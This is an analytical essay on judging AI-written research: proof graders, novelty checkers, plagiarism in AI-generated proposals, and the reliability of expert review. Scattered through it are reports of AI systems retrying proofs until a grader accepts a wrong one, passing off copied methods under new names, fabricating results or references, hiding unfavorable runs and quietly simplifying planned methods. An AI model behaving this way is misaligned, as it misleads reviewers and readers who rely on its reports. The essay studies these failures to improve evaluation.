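
Repeated attempts make it more likely that a grader will accept a wrong proof. If a system writes 20 wrong proofs of the same theorem, and the grader has an independent 5% chance of accepting each, the chance that it accepts at least one is 64%. A system that keeps trying until its grader accepts a proof therefore selects for proofs with errors the grader misses. Further attempts don't make the kernel of a proof checker more likely to accept a wrong step.

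Using several models as graders helps less than it seems to. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading the argument critically himself. Their objections are useful because he can check them, and they often save him time. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as settling the matter, because their errors aren't independent and agreement gives him nothing comparable to check.

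Expert reading has limits as well. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he has given up on fully understanding some famous results in his own field, including the original proof of the PCP theorem. He writes that a reader eventually has to trust the authors and others who have hopefully read the paper. If nobody has read a machine-written proof, there is no such group to trust, so a formal version is more valuable.

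### What experts add to a correct proof

A proof assistant's kernel can verify a proof, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind it, and he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

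Specialists were in much the same position with OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In messages that Aaronson published, she complained that it cited irrelevant work and used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't apply. She had to ask a model what one of the main components was supposed to achieve, and the model combined claims from all over the paper to answer. Fortnow later got a more readable version by asking Claude for one, so part of this problem may be easy to fix.

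Experts also work out what a theorem implies. 张 reports hopes that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP will offer new approaches to P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow is more cautious. Algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a task that is hard for them may not be hard for a computer. The two settings are already known to differ. A fast randomized method can tell whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, but the corresponding question for simple logical circuits is NP-complete. Fortnow concludes that P versus NP remains far out of reach. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%.

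Anthropic proved that the permanent needs circuits of size at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c. This equals n to the power c(log n)^(1/3), so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. But the exponent grows slowly. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it reaches 3 when n is about 134 million. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, so the circuit size actually needed could be far above the proven bound.

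Finally, an expert can identify which part of an argument is new. Another result from the October release, also formalized in Lean, is that five colors aren't enough to color the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colors. The model showed that any coloring with five colors would lead to one with a certain regularity, called weak measurability, and that no such coloring exists. In Computational Complexity's *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), Gasarch says he first assumed that the model had searched for a larger graph, since the previous bound came from a graph with 1,581 points. He could recognize the new step because he knew that mathematicians had studied measurable colorings before but had not used weak measurability to rule out every possible coloring.

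## Whether the contribution is new

A correct proof or a reproducible experiment is not a new contribution if someone has already published the same result. A contribution can fail to be new in four ways, and detecting each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Problem | What the paper shares with earlier work | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | The wording | Software that matches strings of words |
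| Copied method | The procedure, under other names | The earlier paper, and a step-by-step comparison |
| Independent rediscovery | The result, which the system worked out for itself | The same, plus logs that show what the system had read |
| Obvious variation | Most of the idea, with a change that any specialist could have made | Knowledge of what specialists find obvious |

Text-matching services such as Turnitin can catch only copied wording, so they are of little use against a language model, which can easily reword a whole paper.

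Whether a method was copied or rediscovered affects who deserves blame or credit, but the reader learns nothing new either way. The two are also hard to tell apart, because a model may have learned the method from the earlier paper during training, with no record of this in the logs.

### Search, then compare

Automatic novelty checkers extract a paper's main claims, search for similar work and ask a model to compare the two. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that follows these steps using the full texts of earlier papers, and its developers ran it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026. *PRISM* (2026) applies the same steps to check what peer reviewers say about novelty, but uses only the titles and abstracts of earlier papers.

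Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, put such a check at the end of an idea generator that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe its steps:

1. The model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, reads the results and writes another query, for up to ten rounds or 100 papers.
2. It scores the papers for relevance and keeps the top ten.
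3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten in turn, and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same.

The search can miss an earlier paper that uses different terms or isn't in the database. *NoveltyScope* (2026), which describes another checker, likewise notes that its verdicts hold only for the collection it searched. Even when the search finds the right paper, the model may not recognize that two descriptions refer to the same procedure. And a check that compares a proposal with one paper at a time will tend to pass a proposal that combines three earlier papers.

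New vocabulary can hide copying, as it did in one of the proposals that Si and colleagues published as examples. The proposal used a "resonance graph" to estimate a language model's uncertainty. An earlier paper had used the same construction under its ordinary name, a weighted adjacency matrix, and the other steps of the two methods also matched one to one. The earlier paper's authors confirmed the match.

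### Experts who expected plagiarism

Gupta and Pruthi found that case by asking 13 experts to assume that a document was plagiarized and to look for its source. The 50 documents, all machine-written, were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' generator, four of that team's published examples, and ten papers from the original version of The AI Scientist. The experts scored each from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the suspected source's authors and adjusted the score based on the reply.

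Seven documents (14%) had a confirmed score of 5 and five (10%) had a confirmed score of 4, so 24% were copied or heavily borrowed. The share rises to 36% if we include the cases where the source's authors could not be reached. The confirmed cases include five of the 14 documents that the two research teams had chosen to showcase.

The instructions probably made the experts too suspicious. The source authors ruled on 18 accusations and lowered six to a 3 or less. Those who upheld the other 12 had some interest in being recognized as the source. But the experts also had limited time, so they may have missed other copies. The study included no human-written proposals, which is a more serious gap because nobody knows how many of those would have scored 4 or 5 under the same suspicion.

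Detection tools did badly on the same cases. Every document that scored 5 had already passed a search-and-compare check. OpenScholar, a research assistant that searches 45 million papers, listed the true source for only one of the 12 confirmed documents, and Turnitin didn't identify any.

For a larger test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o turn 480 papers into disguised proposals. They tried OpenScholar and Turnitin on 36 of these and the other methods on the full set.

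| Detector | Copies caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o from memory | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet from memory | 1.3% |
| OpenScholar | 0% |
| Turnitin | 0% |

Search was the weaker step. If the models compared papers equally well in both settings, the search found the source about 77% of the time for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. The test contained no original proposals, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

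The disguised proposals were also easier to catch than natural ones, because each had a single source, which came from the generator's own literature search. In ordinary use, the built-in check discarded only about 1% of proposals, yet four of the 36 new proposals that passed it were confirmed direct copies. At those rates, the check caught at most about one direct copy in twelve. This estimate is rough because it is based on four cases and a model from 2024. A current agent that reads full papers and follows their citations should find more sources.

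### Ratings before and after the experiments

Si and colleagues had reported a much more favorable result from the same generator. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and had the generator write 49 ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind. On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the machine's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84.

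The human ideas weren't the writers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their ideas at about the top 43% of their past ideas. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewers linked to earlier papers that made an idea less novel. But they missed the source of the "resonance graph", probably because they were scoring many qualities at once and had no reason to suspect copying.

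Only about 200 of the generator's 4,000 first-draft ideas per topic were distinct. An idea can therefore be absent from the literature and still turn up repeatedly when people run the same system on the same topic.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the first study. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

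| Source of the idea | Projects | Novelty of the proposal | Novelty of the finished project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 24 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Researchers | 19 | 4.91 | 4.90 |

Novelty scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones (p = 0.025). The AI ideas had led at the start, but the finished projects did not differ significantly in novelty (p = 0.59).

Scores for effectiveness fell even further, by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ones, because reviewers could now see whether the method worked. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, since the researchers weren't allowed to change the core method and failing doesn't make a method less new. Other work published in the meantime could have made the ideas look older, but it should have affected both groups. Reviewers most likely give a proposal some credit for novelty based on what is promised in it. For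 example, some AI proposals included studies with native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. The main result held without the six projects that had such a change, so this can be only part of the reason.

Both studies covered only new ways of prompting language models, and the ideas came from a 2024 model, so they provide little evidence about the ideas of current systems. But they do show that a high novelty rating for a proposal is weak evidence that the finished work will look new.

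### Erdős problems with forgotten solutions

Novelty is easier to judge in mathematics, since two proofs of a theorem settle the same question however they are worded. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. An "open" label there means roughly that at least one mathematician has looked for a published solution and found none.

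Language models proved good at finding what those searches had missed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which mathematicians found published solutions with the model's help. The same gap in the records caused trouble when models began to write their own solutions. On Christmas morning in 2025, a student announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333, which he believed was a first for AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user pointed to a solution Erdős had published in 1977.

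Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the fullest account of how such claims shrink. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Aletheia worked through 700 problems marked open:

- It returned 212 answers that its own checker considered potentially correct.
- People reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 63 technically correct.
- Only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.
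- Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had cited the existing solution for five, and the auditors found it for the other four.

In the end, four results seemed new, though the team had at one point counted nine. The experts spent longer searching the literature and working out the intended question than checking the mathematics. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

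Feng and colleagues searched the logs for the four rediscovered solutions and found no sign that the model had taken them from a paper. They could not rule out what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. A proof checker such as Lean cannot detect this, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, a public record of AI work on Erdős problems listed 57 that AI had solved with little human involvement and no known comparable earlier work, and 24 for which people later found such work. So about 30% of the apparently new solutions had a precedent, and people may find precedents for more of the 57 as they search further. Erdős problems are probably an unusually bad case. Feng and colleagues consider such duplication very rare among human mathematicians,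 and think it happened so often here because the solutions were too simple to attract attention.

Other results have held up as new. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 in January 2026, a forum user with a record of finding old solutions looked for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) still notes that an earlier solution can't be ruled out, and the mathematician Terence Tao said that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

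A paper can prove a new theorem and still fail to credit earlier work for parts of the proof. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with tools from a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. The result was new, but one of the mathematicians in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) complains that the model's paper did not properly reference closely related earlier ideas.

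### Ideas that have already failed

A system can also revive an idea that later research has discredited. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) calls this "confident rediscovery" and gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. Many early studies supported the theory, but a large replication across several laboratories in 2016 found little evidence for it. A system that retrieves mainly the early studies could propose a new intervention based on the effect, with real and relevant citations. A novelty checker might well pass the proposal, since nobody has published that particular intervention. To catch this, the checker would also have to search for failed replications of the findings the proposal relies on.

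Chauhan measures the underlying bias as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology this is 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. Chauhan assumes that retrieval, writing and automatic evaluation each favor positive results, by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.18. The 36% is a measured replication rate, but the three factors are rough guesses based on related research. Chauhan did not test a working system, so the paper offers a plausible mechanism but no evidence of how often it occurs.

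Publication bias weakens every novelty check. Chauhan cites a study of social-science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. An idea may be missing from the literature because several people tried it, found no effect and never wrote it up, and no search of published papers will reveal that.

### Novelty judges against experts

Tests of novelty checkers are recent. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) provides 1,381 research ideas with expert judgements on a five-point scale, which developers can compare with their checkers' results. *NovBench* (2026) points out that researchers had rarely tested models' written assessments of novelty, as opposed to their scores.

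The clearest comparison with experts is about research questions. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reconstructed the questions behind published computer-science papers and had GPT-5.5 write five alternatives from the same background literature. Two experts and two models then judged which question was less obvious in 50 cases.

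| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but with the models in only 22% to 40%. The scoring rule accounts for part of the models' preference for GPT-5.5's questions, because it compared the best of GPT-5.5's five questions with a single question from the authors. If all six were equally good and a judge scored them at random without ties, GPT-5.5 would win 83% of the time. The rule can't explain why the experts tended to prefer the authors' questions. They found many of the generated questions narrow and too close to the background papers.

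Simple similarity measures don't detect that narrowness. On two standard measures of similarity in meaning, the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated ones were. It worked better to ask a model directly how tightly each question was tied to one source. On Gemini's scale from 0 to 3, the authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's best ones averaged 1.35, in line with the experts' complaint. A model may therefore be more useful for answering a specific question about an idea than for rating its novelty.

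These judges did not search for earlier papers, so the study tests their taste more than their knowledge of the literature. Search is most useful for showing that something is not new. Once a program has found a close match, a specialist can compare the two papers and settle the matter. A search that finds no match is much weaker evidence that the work is new. If 24% of proposals were copied and a check caught 60% of the copies without any false alarms, 11% of the proposals that passed would still be copies. Even when the search has found every relevant paper, specialists still have to judge whether a small change to known work was obvious.

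## What expert reviewers judge, and how reliably

After programs have checked a paper's references, numbers, code and proofs, experts still have to judge whether the experiment tests the claim, whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the result matters and whether a change to known work was obvious.

Suppose a machine-written manuscript presents a memory module that helps a chatbot remember earlier instructions. The references are real, the code matches the described method, and a rerun gives the same scores. A specialist may still notice that every test conversation was short enough for the chatbot to read in full, so the module was not needed. If the conversations were long enough, the specialist might ask whether tests on two datasets and one model justify a claim about chatbots in general. Even a well-supported improvement is of little use if people can get the same benefit by switching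 to a model that reads longer texts.

These questions have no answer key, so researchers can't count a reviewer's errors. Instead, they usually measure how much different experts agree about the same paper. Low agreement shows that a single opinion is weak evidence, though experts who agree can still be wrong.

### How often two committees disagree

In 2021, the NeurIPS organizers sent some submissions to two committees without telling either one. Each committee had its own reviewers and its own area chair, who recommended a decision. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees disagreed on acceptance for 203 of 882 papers (23.0%).

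On average, each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers. If both committees had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The observed disagreement rate was 23.0%, so expert review removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. The observed rate also slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

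One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

The organizers later showed the area chairs both sets of reviews and got feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. The chair called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. Some disagreements were about how much a contribution was worth. Others arose because one committee had found a faulty proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed, and automatic checks could help with those.

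### How many reviewers a paper needs

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many reviewers are enough. Before any discussion, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575. According to Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, a paper at that conference usually had four reviewers. If four people judged each copy independently, the correlation between two single reviewers would be about 0.25. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the effect of averaging, then gives the expected correlation between two panels of n reviewers:

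correlation = 0.25n / (1 + 0.25(n − 1)) = n / (n + 3)

| Reviewers on each panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The first few reviewers raise reliability the most, and it takes about twelve to reach 0.80. If the committees had only three reviewers each, the same calculation would give a reliability of 0.31 for a single reviewer, and nine reviewers would be enough to reach 0.80.

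Huang's own estimates are more optimistic. Using 134,912 public ICLR reviews, Huang attributes 38% to 58% of the variation in individual scores to the paper, depending on the year. But these scores were recorded after the reviewers had seen each other's opinions, so the model attributes some of their convergence to the paper's quality, a bias Huang acknowledges. Huang's simulated committees of four disagreed about 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% in the real experiment.

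The right number of reviewers per paper also depends on what the reviews are for. Spreading the reviews across as many papers as possible gives the best estimate of a system's average quality. With the correlation of 0.25, one review for each of 280 papers gives a margin of error about a quarter smaller than four reviews for each of 70 papers. But a single review per paper is a poor way to find the best papers.

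### FARS: reviewers with access to the code

Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers on social media to review papers that FARS produced in its first public run. From 583 applications, they selected 88 people, mostly PhD students. All had reviewed before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20 papers. In March and April 2026, 55 of them wrote 282 valid reviews covering 140 of the 166 papers from the run. Of these 140 papers, 45 had one reviewer, 48 had two and 47 had three.

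Reviewers could open each paper's code, logs and raw outputs, and had to check the manuscript against them. They gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. They also scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and their own confidence from 1 to 5. The scales came from ICLR, but the rubric was adapted to FARS. Reviewers were told not to mark papers down for being short and to treat a carefully disproved hypothesis as a full contribution.

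The average paper scored 3.23, well below the threshold, and no reviewer gave any paper more than a 6. Sixteen papers (11.4%) averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. A paper with more than one reviewer could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6, which happened for two of the 95 such papers. If those reviewers had assigned their 6s at random, one or two papers would have received only 6s, so the data contain no sign that reviewers agreed on which papers were best.

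Agreement between reviewers was generally low. For papers with several reviewers, the highest and lowest ratings were 2.0 points apart on average, compared with about 2.3 points for ratings drawn at random from the overall distribution. Tang and colleagues correctly call this level of disagreement normal for machine-learning conferences, but the NeurIPS experiment shows how little reviewers at such conferences agree. The average rating for the whole collection is much more reliable than the rating of any one paper.

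### What went with a high rating

Contribution had the strongest correlation with the overall rating (0.74), followed by soundness (0.65) and presentation (0.45). Presentation had the highest average score, at 2.46, and contribution the lowest, at 2.00. This fits the idea that good writing has become a poor guide to research quality. Reviewers probably judge these qualities less separately than the correlations suggest, because the same reviewer gave all the scores and may raise every one for a paper they like.

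Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the reviewers' praise and criticism into categories. By its count, 57.4% of reviews praised the motivation and 31.9% praised the novelty. Praise for novelty varied more with the score than praise for motivation did. It appeared in 54.0% of the reviews that gave a 6, compared with 21.5% of those that gave a 0 or a 2.

Nearly all reviews (92.9%) criticized the experiments, including every review that gave a score of 6. The most common complaints were that the paper used too few datasets or covered too narrow a domain, and that the results might not generalize. Almost a third of reviews objected to weak baselines. A program can count datasets, but whether there are enough depends on how broad the paper's claim is.

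### Integrity problems

Reviewers also looked for eight kinds of integrity failure. The table shows how many of the 282 reviews Claude classified as describing each one, and how many of those also recorded a formal violation.

| Failure | Reviews that described it | Of these, with a formal violation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased experimental design, such as leaked test data or hidden unfavorable runs | 64 | 22 |
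| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Empty or confidently wrong reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused references | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

Reviewers described at least one failure in 44.0% of all reviews but recorded a violation in only 16.7%. Under the rubric, only deception and claims that the files contradicted counted as violations, so an unfair comparison could count as an ordinary weakness.

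At least one reviewer recorded a violation for 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). The reviews contain 47 violations in all, so for at least 31 of the 39 papers, only one reviewer recorded a violation. Some of these papers had only one reviewer, but others had more. For example, only one of the three reviewers of a paper rated 6, 6 and 4 raised integrity concerns. Reviewers also disagreed at NeurIPS, where the two committees flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, but only three papers were flagged by both. The 27.9% therefore depends on how many people reviewed each paper, and it would probably have been higher with more reviewers.

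Tang and colleagues conclude that this kind of audit reliably catches the gravest faults. But they measured how often reviewers who described a fault also recorded a violation. This doesn't show how often reviewers missed a fault, which would require planted errors to measure. The low count for false novelty is also a reason to doubt the conclusion, because experts who searched for plagiarism in Gupta and Pruthi's study found much more of it, though in papers and proposals from other systems.

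Violations were far more common in reviews that gave a 0 (43.5%) than in those that gave a 6 (2.0%). One reason may be that the weakest papers had the most problems. Reviewers would also have lowered their rating when they found a problem, and may have checked a paper less carefully if they liked it.

### How far to trust the FARS ratings

The study has several other limitations:

- Reviewers chose their own papers, and nobody reviewed 26 of the 166. People may have picked papers that looked interesting, or ones that looked easy to dismiss.
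- The developers wrote the rubric, and two of the system's six developers are on the list of reviewers.
- Three of the 284 reviews originally submitted didn't match the paper they were filed under. The developers reassigned one and removed the other two.
- In 74.5% of the reviews, the reviewer disclosed using a language model. Most said it was for polishing or summarizing, but a reviewer who relies on a model's summary may miss what the summary leaves out.
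- Everyone knew that a machine had written the papers, and the panel reviewed no human papers for comparison.

The panel reviewed no human papers, so we can't know what it would have given an average ICLR submission, and the 3.23 can't be compared directly with scores from the conference. The rubric's leniency towards short papers should have raised the scores, while its instruction not to assume good faith may have lowered them.

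The developers also ran an automated reviewer, which gave 165 papers an average score of 5.00, nearly two points above the human average. Even so, only 1.8% of the papers reached a 6. Tang and colleagues therefore use the automated scores only to compare systems with each other.

### Other ways to use experts

Other developers have asked experts for different kinds of judgement. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), experts checked individual statements. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they judged a mix of machine-written and human-written papers. In *Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), they judged summaries instead of the papers themselves.

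| Study | What the experts saw | Human papers for comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 140 whole papers, with code and logs | None | Average of 3.23 out of 10 |
| Mitchener and colleagues | 102 statements from three reports | None | 79.4% accurate |
| Wu and colleagues | Five whole machine-written papers | 15 | Scores broadly similar to the human papers |
| Gao and colleagues | Summary cards of 40 machine-written papers | 90 | Average of 3.14 out of 5, close to mid-tier journals |

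Kosmos analyzes a dataset that a scientist supplies, searches the literature and writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper. The experts didn't see the cited code or papers, so they had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it themselves. This made them less likely to repeat the system's mistakes.

Expert reviewers confirmed 85.5% of Kosmos's statements about data analysis and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) of those that interpreted or combined results. With so few statements in the last group, its true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the ordering makes sense, because interpretation is the hardest part to check with a program. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

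The way the organizers handled uncertain answers may have raised the scores. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the organizers clarified it or added information, then asked for a definite verdict. A reader of the original report wouldn't have that help.

Rating single statements gives a clear error rate but doesn't measure the quality of the whole study. Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy about five of them would be wrong. Whether these errors invalidate the discovery depends on which claims are wrong. Mitchener and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to lead to interesting findings.

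### What blinding hides

Experts who know that a machine wrote a paper may judge it more harshly, or may be impressed that a machine could write it. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid both reactions with a blinded comparison. Ten experts in medical AI rated 20 papers about detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The Medical AI Scientist wrote five of them, and the other 15 came from three conferences. The researchers removed the fonts and layouts of the human papers so the format wouldn't reveal their source.

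The experts rated novelty, coherence, coverage (how comprehensive the experiments were), clarity and reproducibility from 1 to 5. The machine-written papers did about as well as the human ones on everything except coverage, where they scored 3.44 against 3.68. But five papers on one task are too few to show that the system generally writes papers of conference quality.

The blinding may also have been incomplete. Wu and colleagues favored highly cited human papers, and a specialist may well have recognized some of them.

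A more serious problem is that the experts judged only the text. They scored reproducibility by how much detail the paper gave, without running anything. Yet Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when a planned method is too complicated, the system may implement a simplified version. An expert who never sees the code can't notice this and may even credit the paper with the more sophisticated method.

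It is hard to blind reviewers who can see a paper's artifacts, because the logs of an automated run show where the paper came from. A study could use one panel to judge the contribution of anonymized papers and another to check the same papers against their artifacts.

### What selection hides

A system's best papers can be much better than its typical ones, so readers need to know how the developers chose the papers that experts saw. Camyla designs programs that outline organs or tumors in medical images. Gao and colleagues ran it twice on each of 31 datasets, and it wrote a paper only when one of its designs beat the best existing method. This happened in 40 of the 62 runs, so the average quality of its papers doesn't reflect more than a third of its runs. Human researchers also tend to publish their successes, which makes comparing Camyla's papers with journal papers less unfair, but the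 comparison doesn't show how often the system fails.

Camyla also tried an average of about 28 designs per dataset in one run and 17 in the other, so some of the improvement may be luck.

The Kosmos developers considered the three reports in their test "representative", but a random draw from all reports would have been better evidence. The FARS team avoided this problem by giving out every paper its system had finished, though it let the reviewers choose among them.

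One acceptance can mean almost nothing when review is noisy and developers submit many papers. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, a paper rejected by one had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If developers submitted ten such papers, the chance of at least one acceptance would be about 80%. It is therefore hard to interpret an acceptance, like the one The AI Scientist had at a workshop, unless the developers report how many papers they wrote and submitted.

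### What summaries hide

Gao and colleagues summarized their 40 papers and 90 journal papers from 2025 as cards with the same headings (problem, contributions, method, findings and conclusion). Fifteen reviewers each scored 30 cards. This is quick and removes differences in format, but a card repeats the paper's own claims, so reviewers can judge whether the idea sounds good and the experiments sound sufficient but have little chance of finding an unreported flaw. Si and colleagues found that machine-generated ideas lost their lead in novelty once reviewers saw the finished projects. Reviewers may similarly rate a paper higher from its summary than they would from the full text.

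The cards also did a poor job of separating good journals from middling ones. These are the average scores, which Gao and colleagues label as provisional:

| Reviewers | Top journals | Middle tier | Lower tier | Camyla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five senior | 3.36 | 3.22 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Ten junior | 3.21 | 3.11 | 2.43 | 3.05 |
| All | 3.26 | 3.15 | 2.56 | 3.14 |

Gao and colleagues' placement of Camyla's papers at the boundary between the top and middle tiers holds only for the senior reviewers' scores. The junior reviewers put the papers slightly below the middle tier. The sample included only ten papers from top journals, so if the cards were distributed evenly, the senior reviewers' average for those journals came from about a dozen reviews. With so few reviews, the gap of 0.15 between the top and middle tiers could easily be noise. It is clearer that both groups preferred Camyla's papers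 to those from the lower tier, at least in summary.

### Studies with human participants

In studies of people, experts also have to judge the design, which a rerun of the analysis doesn't test. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produced three psychology papers on visual memory, mental rotation and mental imagery. It ran on several models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each paper took about 17 hours and cost about $114, not counting roughly $4,500 for participants.

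People contributed more to this research than those figures suggest. The researchers gave the system tasks and a questionnaire that psychologists had already validated, checked the draft experiment, launched it by hand and monitored messages from participants. An expert assessing the design is therefore partly assessing other psychologists' work.

All three papers used the same data from 288 participants, of whom 277 provided usable results. For the third paper, the system had calculated that it needed 566 participants, but it then reported that the relationships it was looking for were negligible. If the calculation was based on the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, 277 participants would give a chance of only about 50%. A sample of that size can rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. A program can compare the planned sample with the actual one, but someone who knows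 the field has to decide whether a weak relationship would matter to the theory.

Wehr and colleagues judge the system comparable to experienced researchers in reasoning and rigor, but weaker in conceptual nuance and theoretical interpretation. Four of the seven authors are affiliated with the company that built the system, so psychologists with no stake in it should repeat the assessment, preferably alongside human-written papers.

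### Questioning the authors

An editor can also test whether a paper's listed authors understand it. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that judges papers mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims, tried this in August 2026. The Chinese news report *AI代写论文露馅？* (机器之心, 2026) describes how Nihar Shah, one of the editors-in-chief, informally picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and asked their authors to meet him.

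He met authors from seven papers. For three of the papers, they couldn't answer basic questions, such as those about the notation or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. For another three, they could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. One author, trying to explain an analysis, unintentionally described p-hacking, which means changing the analysis until the result becomes significant.

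Only one paper's author answered every question. Shah found a major error in one of that paper's main conclusions, and the author acknowledged it. So an author can understand a paper well and still be wrong about a main conclusion. The journal rejected all ten papers but allowed this author to resubmit a corrected version.

The trial can't show how common such authors are, because the sample was small and came entirely from papers editors already considered weak. It also didn't establish how much of each paper a machine had written. Dealing with eight papers took Shah 20 to 25 hours, at a journal whose submissions had tripled in a year.

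Shah and three colleagues have since proposed a cheaper version, a supervised exam on the author's own contributions to a paper (*greCAPTCHA*, 2026). According to 机器之心, 31 researchers took it on one of their own papers and on an unfamiliar one. The scores separated the two fairly well, but even at the best setting the exam misclassified about one in five cases. Some participants complained about rigid grading, and others said they couldn't answer questions about parts their co-authors had written.

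## Whether a language model can replace the expert reviewer

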